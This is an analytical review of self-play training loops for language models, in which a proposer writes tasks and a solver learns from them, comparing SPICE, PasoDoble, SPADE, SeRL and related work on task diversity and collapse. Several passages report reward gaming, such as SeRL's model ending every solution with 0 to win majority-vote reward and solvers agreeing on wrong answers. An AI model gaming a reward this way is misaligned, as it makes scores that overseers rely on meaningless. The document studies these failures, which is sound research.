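A prompt can also steer the proposer without showing it any examples. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and solver on tool use, in which a model responds to a request by calling software functions such as a flight search. The proposer writes the request, a menu of tools and the correct calls. Each prompt sets the domain (one of 32, such as insurance or weather), the number of tools on the menu, the number of calls in the answer, and whether the request is a single message or part of a conversation. A program samples these settings at random, with every domain equally likely.

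Acikgoz and colleagues say they consistently found such specifications essential for avoiding mode collapse, and that without them proposers wrote repetitive tasks from a narrow range. None of their ablations removes the specification, so this is an observation, not a measured result. The claim is plausible because GRPO compares four tasks written from the same specification, so weather tasks don't compete with insurance tasks. The proposer's reward doesn't depend on whether a task belongs to its assigned domain, but an admission gate removes near-duplicates and preserves a mix of domains when it cuts 10,000 candidate tasks to 2,000 for the solver.

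The specification contains very little information, since choosing one of 32 equally likely domains takes only log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If the domain is insurance, everything the proposer writes about it still has to come from its own weights. The domain list can keep travel tasks in the training set, but every one of them could still be about a flight and a hotel.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five tool-use benchmarks rose from 24.9 to 47.8, slightly above the 46.1 it reached with the best of four curated datasets. In longer runs, smaller models typically peaked around the third iteration and levelled off or declined slightly, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving. So the specifications didn't guarantee continued progress, although limited model capacity may explain the plateau better than a loss of diversity does.

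### How little is enough?

R-Few used thousands of human questions, but *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from only 500 mathematics questions. Its prompts mixed these with questions the model had recently written. Filters removed near-copies and questions of unsuitable difficulty, and a majority vote supplied the answers. After one round, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 48.6 on the benchmark MATH-500, slightly below the 49.7 it reached after one round of reinforcement learning on 7,500 human questions with correct answers. After three rounds of SeRL, it scored 52.6.

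When the team removed the difficulty filter, the score fell to 11.6, even though the 500 human questions were still available for the prompts. The model had learned to end every solution with the answer 0, so its answers agreed with each other and earned the full reward. Human examples can keep a proposer on topic without protecting the solver from a flawed intrinsic reward.

Some narrow tasks may need no examples. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic loop, a proposer that wrote one problem at a time and trained as it went produced more varied problems than a model that wrote 6,400 in advance. But in arithmetic, larger numbers and longer expressions can count as variety, so the result may not hold for broader subjects.

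*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that purely closed loops degrade. It is still unknown how little outside grounding would prevent this. In their words, "no one has established the exchange rate." They cite one experiment in which a very small amount helped. When models criticised their own work over ten rounds, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round made it rise again. Those models were revising answers rather than training on them, so the result doesn't show how many human examples a self-improving loop needs.

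Model collapse theory doesn't provide a practical number either. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, shows that even a minor outside source of data changes the long-run outcome. But the new outcome is a different kind of deterioration, which he calls degeneration, so a small amount of outside data may not preserve the original variety.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability when models repeatedly learn to imitate a mixture of the two. The required ratio rises steeply as the rarest kind of output becomes rarer. If that kind makes up 1% of the human data and the model samples at the standard temperature of 1, their condition requires more than 2/0.01² = 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary,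 so a loop might stay stable with far fewer. The theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

Rare subjects are also a practical problem for R-Few. If a subject accounts for 23 of WebInstruct's 232,000 questions, a random 1% sample has a 79% chance of missing it, and a 5% sample has a 31% chance. A subject missing from the 1% sample is missing from every set of five examples drawn from it, even though there are more than 500 trillion such sets. The proposer would have to come up with the subject without a human example, and a benchmark average would be unlikely to reveal the gap.

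*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* trains each generation on a fixed quota of real data and forecasts the chance that coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen level within a set number of rounds. Researchers could run a similar test on R-Few by varying the number of human questions and tracking rare subjects separately. Rare subjects would probably need many more examples than common ones, which would probably need few or none.

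## SPICE: questions and answers taken from documents

R-Few's proposer reads a few human-written questions and then writes a new one. In SPICE, a loop developed mainly at Meta, the proposer instead reads a document and writes a question about it, along with the answer. The documents are ordinary web text, so nobody has to write questions or label anything. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that closed loops stall because they run out of new material and amplify their own factual errors, and that a large collection of documents solves both problems.

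### From a passage to a reward

SPICE uses the same weights for the proposer and the solver. As proposer, the model gets a passage of up to 5,992 tokens and writes either a multiple-choice question with four options or a free-form question with a short answer. The prompt requires a question that connects several facts from the passage and can be understood without it. As solver, the model then answers the question eight times without seeing the passage. Each answer scores 1 if it matches the proposer's answer and 0 otherwise.

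The passage grounds the input, because the proposer writes questions from it, and the reward, because the answer key comes from it instead of from a vote.

If the solver matches the key in a share p of its attempts, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p). The proposer's reward is

r = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)²/0.02)

Since p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − ½)², this simplifies to

r = exp(−50(p − ½)⁴)

The fourth power makes the curve nearly flat around p = ½. Here it is beside R-Zero's formula, 1 − 2|p − ½|:

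| Correct answers out of 8 | SPICE reward | R-Zero formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 8 | 0.04 | 0 |

A flatter reward curve should slow the narrowing a little, though the paper doesn't test this. If the solver gets half the geometry questions and three-quarters of the rate questions right, the rewards for the two subjects differ by 0.5 under R-Zero's formula and by 0.18 under SPICE's.

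The proposer receives a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formatted question, but nothing checks that the answer is correct or that it came from the passage. This is a particular risk with multiple-choice questions. If the key is an arbitrary option and the solver guesses at random, the solver matches the key in two of eight attempts on average, and the proposer's average reward is about 0.68. That is more than it earns for a sound question that the solver gets right seven times out of eight. Liu, Jin and colleagues don't report that the model exploited this, but they also don't report how many of its answer keys were correct.

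To update the proposer, SPICE compares eight attempts at writing a question about the same passage. It subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, and uses no KL penalty. As in R-Few, questions written from different material aren't compared directly, but the proposer can still learn a habit that it applies to every passage.

### What the proposer knows and the solver doesn't

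In a closed loop, the questions and the answers come from the same knowledge. Liu, Jin and colleagues call this information symmetry and say it makes the questions become simpler and more repetitive. A document breaks the symmetry because the proposer can ask about something the model couldn't have recalled on its own. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly argues that lasting improvement requires roles with different information and an active search for more information.

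Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, state the idea mathematically for a loop that trains on open-ended tasks. They use a grading rubric where SPICE has an answer. With d for the document, q for the question and a for the answer, their two conditions become

I(q; d) > 0

I(a; d | q) = H(a | q) − H(a | q, d) > 0

I(q; d) is above zero when the question depends on the document. I(a; d | q) is above zero when the document gives information about the answer beyond what the question gives. If a solver assigns equal probability to a question's four options, it is missing log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and a passage that settles the answer supplies both. If the solver is already certain of the correct answer, there is no missing information for it to learn.

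Neither condition guarantees semantic diversity. A proposer could ask for a date from every passage, such as the year of a battle, a patent, or a volcanic eruption. Each question would depend on its document, and the solver might not know any of the answers. This information asymmetry would give the solver something to learn, but all the questions would test the same skill.

### Harder questions from the same passage

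The paper's main example of progress is a passage about the scale of the solar system. At step 50, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage gives as 3,475 km. At step 480, it asked about an alien moon of the same diameter, 374,000 km from its planet, that exactly covers a star the size of the Sun during an eclipse. How far away is the star? Equal apparent sizes mean equal ratios of diameter to distance, so the distance is

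374,000 × 1,391,000/3,475 ≈ 149.7 million km

The answer in the key is 149.6 million km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun given in the passage. The later question takes much more reasoning, although a solver that has memorized this distance could pick the right option without any.

Saved versions of the model show the same trend on 128 documents. A solver from step 200 correctly answered 55% of the step-200 proposer's questions, but only 35% of the latest proposer's. Later solvers raised the success rate on the step-200 proposer's questions to 85%.

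The questions became harder, but this doesn't show whether they became more or less diverse, because a proposer could learn one reliable way to complicate a fact and apply it to every passage.

### Higher scores, with smaller gains in a rerun

Liu, Jin and colleagues trained four base models for 640 iterations on 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half general. They averaged the results over eleven benchmarks:

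| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B proposer with documents | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE came first with every base model. It also beat a version in which a much larger model wrote the questions from documents but wasn't updated during training, so a proposer that adapts to the solver seems to help.

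The exact margins are less certain. Of SPICE's 44 individual benchmark scores, 20 are identical to another score for the same base model, either from a rival method or from before training. These include all four scores on the 2024 AIME, even though each is an average over 32 runs. A few ties are expected, but this many suggest errors in the table.

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, reran SPICE with their own prompts and documents and found a smaller advantage over R-Zero. Averaged over nine benchmarks, SPICE led by 2.0 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.2 with Qwen3-8B. The original paper's scores on the same benchmarks give leads of 4.8 and 1.7. The rerun is an imperfect check because Fan and colleagues took R-Zero's scores from another paper and were testing a competing method, but it suggests the original leads were optimistic.

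### Taking the documents away

The experiment most relevant to diversity compares SPICE with and without documents on Qwen3-4B. The model's average score was 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Liu, Jin and colleagues conclude that grounding in a corpus is critical for sustained improvement.

This measures accuracy. The paper reports no Vendi score, count of duplicate questions or other measure of question diversity in its main text or appendix. Documents may have helped by making the questions more diverse, the answer keys more accurate, or both, since removing them changes both the proposer's input and the source of the key. The paper doesn't explain where the answers came from in the version without documents.

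That version may not be SPICE with one part removed. Its score of 40.7 equals the average for Absolute Zero, a coding loop with different tasks and a different update rule. Another ablation supposedly used SPICE with Absolute Zero's reward formula, but its scores match the Absolute Zero baseline on all eleven benchmarks. If the paper reused the baseline in both places, the 3.2-point gap reflects several differences besides the documents.

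The experiments with different types of document are more informative:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning | Average of all eleven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 | 45.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

The paper gives an overall average of 43.2 for the mathematical documents and concludes that the mixture works best. But the eleven scores it prints for them average 45.0, so the two are effectively tied. (Recalculating another ablation in the same way gives 45.1 for free-form questions alone, again slightly above the full system.)

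Even so, mathematical documents clearly helped most with mathematics and general documents with general reasoning. The solver never reads the documents, so their subjects probably affected it through the questions. They could also have affected it through the weights it shares with the proposer, because the proposer is prompted to quote the passage in its output and the model then trains on that output. Either way, the result suggests that the proposer followed the broad subjects of its documents, but it can't show whether the questions within a subject were varied.

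### Documents in the questions but not in the key

DARC allows a cleaner separation of the two kinds of grounding. Its proposer learns to write questions from documents at a requested difficulty, then stops training. A copy of the solver reads the document and answers each question eight times, and the majority answer serves as the reference answer. The solver in training sees only the question.

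Fan and colleagues removed the document from the vote but kept it in the proposer's prompt. With Qwen3-4B, the mathematics average fell from 66.7 to 65.0 and the general reasoning average from 34.1 to 33.6. The untrained model had scored 53.1 and 27.9, so most of the improvement remained when the answer key was not based on a document.

One reason may be that reading the document barely improved the answers. On questions where the untrained Qwen3-4B got different results with and without the document, it did better with the document only 50.9% of the time. For documents longer than 5,000 tokens, this fell to 39.2%, perhaps because irrelevant text interfered.

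This is some evidence that a document matters more as a source of questions than as a source of answers. But DARC's proposer also trains with an outside judge that penalises questions unrelated to the document, and SPICE gets its answer key differently, by having the proposer write each answer with its question. The experiment also measures only accuracy, so the remaining gains may not have come from diversity.

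### When the proposer ignores the document

Putting a document in the prompt doesn't force the proposer to use it. SCOPE rewards its proposer for moderately difficult tasks, but only if a frozen copy of the original model finds that the task is grounded in the document and refers to things the solver can look up.

When Kwan and colleagues removed these checks, the proposer drifted toward generic tasks that were still moderately difficult but had little to do with their documents. The team describes the tasks as converging to a narrow distribution, even though every prompt contained a fresh Wikipedia article. The average benchmark score kept pace with the full system's for two iterations, but in the third it fell to 37.4, below the untrained model's 37.7, while the full system reached 43.1. The paper gives no figure for the loss of diversity, and because the team removed both checks together,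 it is hard to tell which mattered more.

SPICE has no such gate, but its questions may be more closely tied to the passage because its proposer must also supply an answer. In SCOPE, the proposer writes only the task, and a separate judge writes the grading criteria.

A proposer can also stay on topic but keep choosing the same parts of a document. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) traced questions back to the sentences that supported them. Early questions covered most of the text, and later ones returned repeatedly to the same places. Five kinds of prompt often led to the same passages, and formatting affected the choice. Adding a banner that called a paragraph the most important passage, without changing the paragraph's content, raised the share of questions about it from 25.2% to 36.3%.

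These models weren't training on a reward, and they wrote thousands of questions from a small collection of documents. SPICE returns to each document only a few times, so repetition within a document matters less. Formatting shared across documents could matter more, because a proposer may find the same kind of irrelevant material in thousands of web pages if they contain leftover menus or markup. When Alimaskina and colleagues scattered a piece of fake markup through documents, more than half of the questions in many of their tests were about it. Giving the proposer a particular sentence to ask about reduced the bias.

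### PasoDoble: documents plus a reward for novelty

PasoDoble, introduced in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2025), also has a proposer write a question and answer from a text passage, but it adds a reward for novelty. It trains the proposer and solver as separate models and takes the passages from a large mathematical corpus.

If the solver gets a share p of its six attempts right, the proposer's reward is

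r = (1.1 − p) + 0.2(1 − m)

where m is the share of the last 100 questions that resemble the new one. The reward is zero if p is 0.2 or less, since such questions often have wrong answer keys, or if m is above 0.7.

The penalty is mild until repetition becomes extreme. If the solver gets two of six attempts right, a question unlike any of the last 100 receives a reward of 0.967. The reward is still 0.847 if 60 of those questions are similar to it, but drops to zero if 71 are. Two questions count as similar if they share more than 30% of their combined vocabulary, so this is another measure of wording. Unlike R-Zero's penalty, this one also compares each question with those from earlier batches.

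Answers written from a passage were often wrong. GPT-5 mini agreed with 73% of the answer keys for questions above the 0.2 threshold that the solver got right only some of the time, but with only 31% for questions at or below the threshold. A reward grounded in a document can still contain many errors if a small model has to work out the answer.

This may explain why the corpus helped only the larger models. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

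| Base model | With passages | Without passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.8 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.2 | 46.2 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smallest models couldn't understand the passages well enough to write correct answers. Removing the novelty reward from the 1.7-billion-parameter model lowered its score by 3.6 points, about three times the drop from removing the passages. The team didn't compare the questions written with and without that reward, so it's unclear whether the lower score came from a loss of diversity.

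They compared questions written with and without passages, which Liu, Jin and colleagues had not done for SPICE. GPT-5 mini sorted 100 question-and-answer pairs from each of several checkpoints into eight areas of mathematics and an "other" category. Questions written with passages covered a broad range of areas throughout the first 200 steps. Algebra, geometry and calculus dominated the questions written without passages, and probability, combinatorics and trigonometry were much rarer.

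The same few subjects dominated from the start, although Zhang and colleagues call this a notable collapse in question diversity. The passages seem to have widened the proposer's initial range more than they stopped it from shrinking. The version without passages apparently kept the novelty reward, so rewarding unfamiliar wording wasn't enough to produce a broad range of subjects. Nine categories are also too coarse to show whether the algebra questions all used the same method. Liu, Yu and colleagues later measured a corpus's effect on diversity more directly in SPADE, where removing the corpus cut the Vendi score per item from 0.68 to 0.04.

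Much of the variety in PasoDoble came directly from the corpus. GPT-5 classified 40% to 49% of the proposer's questions as copied from the passages. The researchers labelled a smaller sample themselves and classified 22% as copied, with most of the rest combining the passage with the model's own knowledge. Copied questions can still be useful to a solver that hasn't seen them, but they can't cover anything missing from the corpus.

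The team also tested how predictable the questions were by giving Qwen3-1.7B the first 80% of each question and counting how often it completed the rest word for word. For questions written with passages, the share was 15% at the start and 12% at step 200. For those written without passages, it rose from 22% to 31%, with a peak of 37% in between. The samples are small, but the rise suggests that the proposer without passages was moving toward questions the model could already predict, while the one with passages was not.

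## SPADE: training environments written from a text corpus

SPADE, from August 2026, turns a passage of text into a small interactive game, whereas SPICE and PasoDoble turn it into a question with a fixed answer. The proposer reads a document and writes a Python program that simulates, for example, a laboratory or a family dispute, and the solver learns by acting in it over several turns. Liu and colleagues also measured how varied the programs were with and without the documents, which makes SPADE the most direct test so far of how input grounding affects diversity.

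### From a web page to a game

The same model weights serve as both proposer and solver. The proposer's prompt contains a document and names one of six skills, such as logical deduction or spatial reasoning. The proposer also draws on a memory of up to 200 of its own earlier environments, favouring those in which a hint had greatly improved the solver's results. The program it writes must have two main functions. One sets up the game and describes the opening situation. The other takes the solver's action, updates the game, and returns a new description and a reward. The prompt instructs the proposer to include hidden information, a goal that takes several actions, and partial credit for progress.

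The corpus has 10,000 mathematics documents and 5,000 science documents. According to SPADE's release page, each prompt contains one of them. The documents include text from textbooks, physics forums and web pages, some of it off topic. One of the first environments was based on a post by someone whose grandfather, almost 90, had co-signed a car loan. In the game, an aunt wants the car, and the solver can read the loan documents, talk to the grandfather or consult a lawyer. The program is about 370 lines long, but its source code shows that the solver can always win in two moves, by asking the grandfather to transfer the title and then checking it. By step 384, SPADE had turned a textbook problem about a heated gas into a laboratory where the solver heats, expands and cools a gas with hidden properties.

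An admission gate runs each program, tries a few actions and discards the program if it crashes. Python code computes the solver's reward, but from rules that the proposer wrote, so the reward is only partly grounded. In the car game, for example, the program picks the state law on joint ownership at random. A high return shows that the solver has learned the game's rules, which may be wrong about the world.

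### Hints and difficulty

After writing an environment, the model writes a hint of a few sentences, this time with the program's source code in its prompt. The hint should explain the key idea without revealing the answer. The solver plays 16 times without the hint and 16 times with it, and the difference is the hint-based regret:

regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

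In one audio task, the hint narrowed the range of settings worth trying and raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35. If the solver wins every time without help, or fails even with the hint, the regret is zero. The aim is to reward environments that the solver doesn't yet win but could learn to.

Regret makes up only 40% of the proposer's reward. Negative regret counts as zero, and regret above 0.15 earns the full 40%. The other 60% depends on how often the solver wins without the hint. The proposer gets all of it when that win rate is between 40% and 60%, and the amount falls steadily to zero at win rates of 15% and 85%.

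The first two rows below use returns from the paper, and the rest are invented. The calculation treats the average return without a hint as the win rate.

| Environment | Return without hint | Return with hint | Regret part | Difficulty part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio task | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Fiber task | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Even odds, useful hint | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
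| A coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| An impossible task | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fiber task has the largest possible gap but earns less reward than a coin toss, because the solver never wins it unaided. The gate doesn't test for games of pure luck, but these were probably uncommon, since a language-model judge rated 97% to 98% of the environments as well posed.

The difficulty target may matter more than the regret, especially in small models. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters both improved even though their average regret was below zero for long stretches, which means the hints often hurt performance.

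Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the proposer and solver reach equilibrium only when the solver plays every valid environment as well as it can. If any environment still had positive regret, the proposer would earn more by switching to it. The proof does not guarantee breadth in practice, because it lets the proposer switch to any valid program, including ones that a real model would almost never write. It also covers only regret, not the blended reward.

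The reward doesn't depend on whether two environments are alike, and the update doesn't protect variety either. In the update, SPADE compares environments for the same skill even when they come from different documents, whereas SPICE compares only questions written from the same passage. The main 30-billion-parameter run also had no KL penalty.

### Diversity with and without the corpus

To measure diversity, Liu and colleagues embedded the text of each environment with SBERT, a sentence-embedding model. They computed Vendi scores from the cosine similarities in samples of 100 environments, then averaged over 20 samples. The score was about 68 for full SPADE and about 4 without the corpus, or 0.68 and 0.04 when divided by the sample size.

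The table also shows each run's best average score on eight benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 50.2. All four runs used the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the same six skills and the same system prompt.

| Run | Environments analysed | Vendi score ÷ sample size | Same, with word-based embeddings | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 3,310 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 58.3 |
| No memory | 3,746 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 53.2 |
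| No proposer training or memory | 4,929 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 40.5 |
| No corpus | 866 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 53.5 |

Between steps 290 and 312, the run without documents produced 41 environments, all of them the same game about a maze with rotating obstacles, with changes only to the layout and some minor rules. Over the same steps, full SPADE produced environments about quantum computing, volcanoes, blood and radar. Liu and colleagues cite a May 2026 blog post in which Hamish Ivison reported a similar collapse without outside text and found that a corpus delayed the collapse longest.

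These ratios depend on sample size because a larger sample contains more near neighbours. A ratio of 0.68 from samples of 100 cannot be compared with ratios from samples of other sizes. In batches of 24, full SPADE scored 20.8 at the start of training and 21.0 at the end, or about 0.87 per environment.

The run without documents was already narrow when training began. Its score in batches of 24 started at about 1.6, rose to 5.2 near step 100 as reinforcement learning widened the range of games, and then fell back to about 2 as training narrowed the range again. So most of the gap between 0.68 and 0.04 comes from how little variety the model produced from the start, and only a small part from variety that training removed. PasoDoble showed the same pattern in its subjects.

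The model's initial diversity is low because, without a document, the prompts for a given skill are much alike, so most of the variety has to come from random sampling. The proposer sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words more than a temperature of 1 does. If one opening word is ten times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is about 46 times as likely at 0.6. The memory may have reduced diversity further by showing the proposer its own earlier games.

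No run removed both the corpus and the memory, raised the temperature, or replaced the documents with a list of topics. A list like Tool-R0's 32 domains might recover much of the lost variety with very little effort. The experiment is strong evidence that documents can keep a proposer's subjects varied, but it doesn't show that a loop needs any documents, let alone 15,000.

### What the documents supplied

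The three runs with the corpus scored between 0.68 and 0.70, so the proposer didn't need training or memory to produce a broad range of subjects. Training for 400 steps didn't narrow that range. This makes sense because the documents are drawn at random, so the reward can change what the proposer does with a document but not which document it gets.

SPADE's proposer could still have learned to ignore the documents, as SCOPE's did when Kwan and colleagues removed the checks on whether its tasks were grounded. SPADE has no such checks, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why its proposer kept using the documents.

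The rest of the system changed the environments' difficulty rather than their subjects. The share of environments that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% to 31% during training. Early on, 25% of the physics environments printed the governing formula in the opening description, and by the end 5% did. The rewards also became more finely graded, from 3.7 distinct levels per environment to 5.8. The documents showed no trend over time and the instructions stayed the same, so the changes probably came from training, the memory or both. The control that removed the proposer's training also removed the memory, so it can't separate their effects.

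A fixed pool of environments, written before training, scored only 0.12. Liu and colleagues leave this pool out of the main comparison because they generated it by a different procedure. They don't say which pool it was, but the description fits one that GPT-5.5 wrote from corpus documents for another ablation. If so, even a stronger model with documents in its prompt can produce a fairly narrow set of environments.

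The Vendi scores also reflect subject matter more than skills. In batches of 24, environments from a single domain scored between 14.8 and 16.5, and a mixture from the whole run scored 21.3. A set can therefore score quite high within one field, and might also score high if every game had the same structure in a different setting.

Liu and colleagues describe a visible shift toward laboratory tasks over SPADE's training. In a batch from step 296, eight of the 24 environments had descriptive names, and seven of those contained the word "Lab". The embeddings don't seem to capture this change, since a classifier trained on them could barely distinguish early environments from late ones, scoring 0.55 where chance is 0.5. Despite their different subjects, a volcano laboratory and a blood laboratory might both require the solver to take a few readings, infer a hidden number and set a dial.

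Repeating the analysis with word-based embeddings doesn't help much, because environments written from documents on different subjects will use different words. A better check would group the environments by the strategy needed to win them. Liu and colleagues have released the environments, so other researchers could do this.

In SPADE's second setting, tool use, a document can be in the prompt without determining the subject of the environment. The documents are code samples, and each prompt also names one of ten everyday domains. In an early example, a snippet of Java database code led to a banking task in which the solver transfers money, pays an invoice and blocks a lost card. The subject appears to have come from the domain list. The paper reports no Vendi score for these environments.

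### The most varied run had the lowest scores

The eight benchmarks cover competition mathematics, science, coding and four categories of Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. SPADE raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average from 50.2 to 58.3. The best fixed set of environments, a hand-built collection of 400 called RLVE, raised it to 53.0. SPADE's lead over RLVE was only 1.7 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.6 in the 4-billion-parameter model.

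About four-fifths of the improvement at 30 billion parameters came from Reasoning Gym, the benchmark most like the training games. Scores rose by 5.4 points in science and 4.1 in coding, but by only 1.3 and 0.9 on the two mathematics competitions.

Removing the corpus lowered the average by 4.8 points, and removing the memory lowered it by 5.1. The memory was about as useful as the corpus, although it didn't increase measured diversity. The run without proposer training or memory had the highest Vendi score of the four but finished 9.7 points below the untrained model, so a wide range of subjects wasn't enough to make the environments useful for training.

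It's odd that this run did so badly, because training on a fixed pool of environments that the same base model wrote in advance raised the average slightly, to 51.4. Environments from an untrained proposer therefore aren't necessarily harmful. The two roles share weights, so training only the solver may have gradually made the model worse at writing environments, but Liu and colleagues don't test this.

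SPADE connects diversity to performance in the run without the corpus. That run reached its best benchmark average at step 111, close to its peak in diversity, and stopped improving as the range of games narrowed again. But the run without memory also did best at step 111, and its diversity never fell. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the loss of diversity caused the plateau.

A comparison between skill lists is more convincing. With two skills instead of six and everything else unchanged, the proposer still read a wide range of documents, but the average fell 4.6 points to 53.7. That drop is nearly as large as the one from removing the corpus, which suggests that varied subjects don't replace varied skills. A Vendi score for the two-skill run would have been useful, because a high score would confirm that the measure can miss a narrow range of skills.

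The reward mattered less than either source of variety. Liu and colleagues tried rewarding the proposer for environments on which the solver's return differed from its recent average for that skill. This method needs no hints, but it can reward hopeless and fully mastered environments equally. The average score still reached 55.9, which preserved about 70% of the full system's gain.

All these scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its average on the same eight benchmarks, so they are somewhat optimistic. The paper estimates the uncertainty in its diversity scores by resampling environments within a run, which doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

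The diversity results also come from only one model. The team trained a Nemotron model of similar size, and its Reasoning Gym scores rose by 2.6 to 9.6 points, but they report no diversity scores for it. They chose the corpus themselves and didn't vary its size or contents. Full SPADE used only 1,513 of the 15,000 documents, so a much smaller corpus might have worked just as well, though a narrower one could have produced narrower environments.

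They also did not measure whether the solver's solutions stayed varied. In their examples, the solver moves from long calculations at the start of a game toward gathering evidence first and working out the answer once. That is often a good way to play, but if most of the games reward the same routine, a solver could become narrow in its approach even while training on thousands of different subjects.

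## Filtering the tasks or grounding the reward: a controlled comparison

In Absolute Zero, Python supplies both the admission gate and the grounded reward, so the results can't show which one keeps training healthy. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop in *Survive or Collapse* and switched the two on and off separately. Their proposer reads no outside documents, so the experiment compares an admission gate with a grounded reward but doesn't test input grounding.

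They conclude that the gate matters more. But they judged each run by its accuracy and didn't measure how varied the tasks were, so the result is only indirect evidence about diversity.

### The loop and its rewards

One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python function, an input and the expected output, and the solver predicts the output.

The solver gives 16 answers to each task. Under the grounded reward, an answer scores 1 if it matches what Python returned and 0 otherwise. Under the intrinsic reward, an answer scores the share of the group that agrees with it:

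r(a) = (number of answers equal to a) / 16

The proposer's reward is 1 − α, where α is the share of eight further attempts that match the answer key. The key is Python's output for a grounded proposer and the proposer's own claimed output for an intrinsic one. As printed, this formula gives the full reward to a task that the solver never gets right, whereas Absolute Zero gives such a task no reward.

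When the gate is on, Python runs each program twice, and the program enters the pool only if both runs finish and return the same output. When the gate is off, every response the system can parse enters the pool.

The team repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), ADD(x, 3), MUL(y, 2)) means "if x is greater than y, then x + 3, otherwise 2y", which gives 8 when x is 5 and y is 2. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer, and the model can't have learned the language from its original training text.

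### Seven combinations

The three settings have two options each, which makes eight combinations. The team ran seven, leaving out the gated run with an intrinsic proposer and a grounded solver.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
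| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every gated run learned and every ungated run collapsed, even when both of the gated run's rewards came from the model's own outputs and both of the ungated run's rewards were grounded. The ungated runs also got worse at two related skills, predicting a program's input and writing code, while the gated runs improved at both skills.

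The results are less one-sided in the artificial language, where, without the gate, only the runs with intrinsic solvers fell well below the starting score. Each score comes from 150 test items and is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the ungated run's 0.58 is hard to distinguish from the gated run's 0.60. The paper also gives only one score per combination, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. In Python, the gap between 0.67 and 0.007 is too large for these uncertainties to matter much.

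### Agreement on a wrong answer

The ungated runs collapsed in two different ways, depending on the solver's reward. With an intrinsic reward, the solver learned to agree with itself. Suppose 12 of its 16 answers share the same mistake and the other four are right. Each wrong answer earns 12/16 = 0.75 and each right one earns 4/16 = 0.25. These are the GRPO advantages under both kinds of reward:

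| Answers | Intrinsic reward | Advantage | Grounded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong | 0.75 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 right | 0.25 | −1.73 | 1 | +1.73 |

The intrinsic update is the exact reverse of the grounded one. As training continues, more of the answers in the group repeat the mistake. Once all 16 agree, each gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the task gives no signal to correct the model. Pu and colleagues call this state a self-consistent attractor.

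They tracked it by measuring the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy. In both ungated Python runs with intrinsic solvers, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver's answers almost all agreed and almost none were correct.

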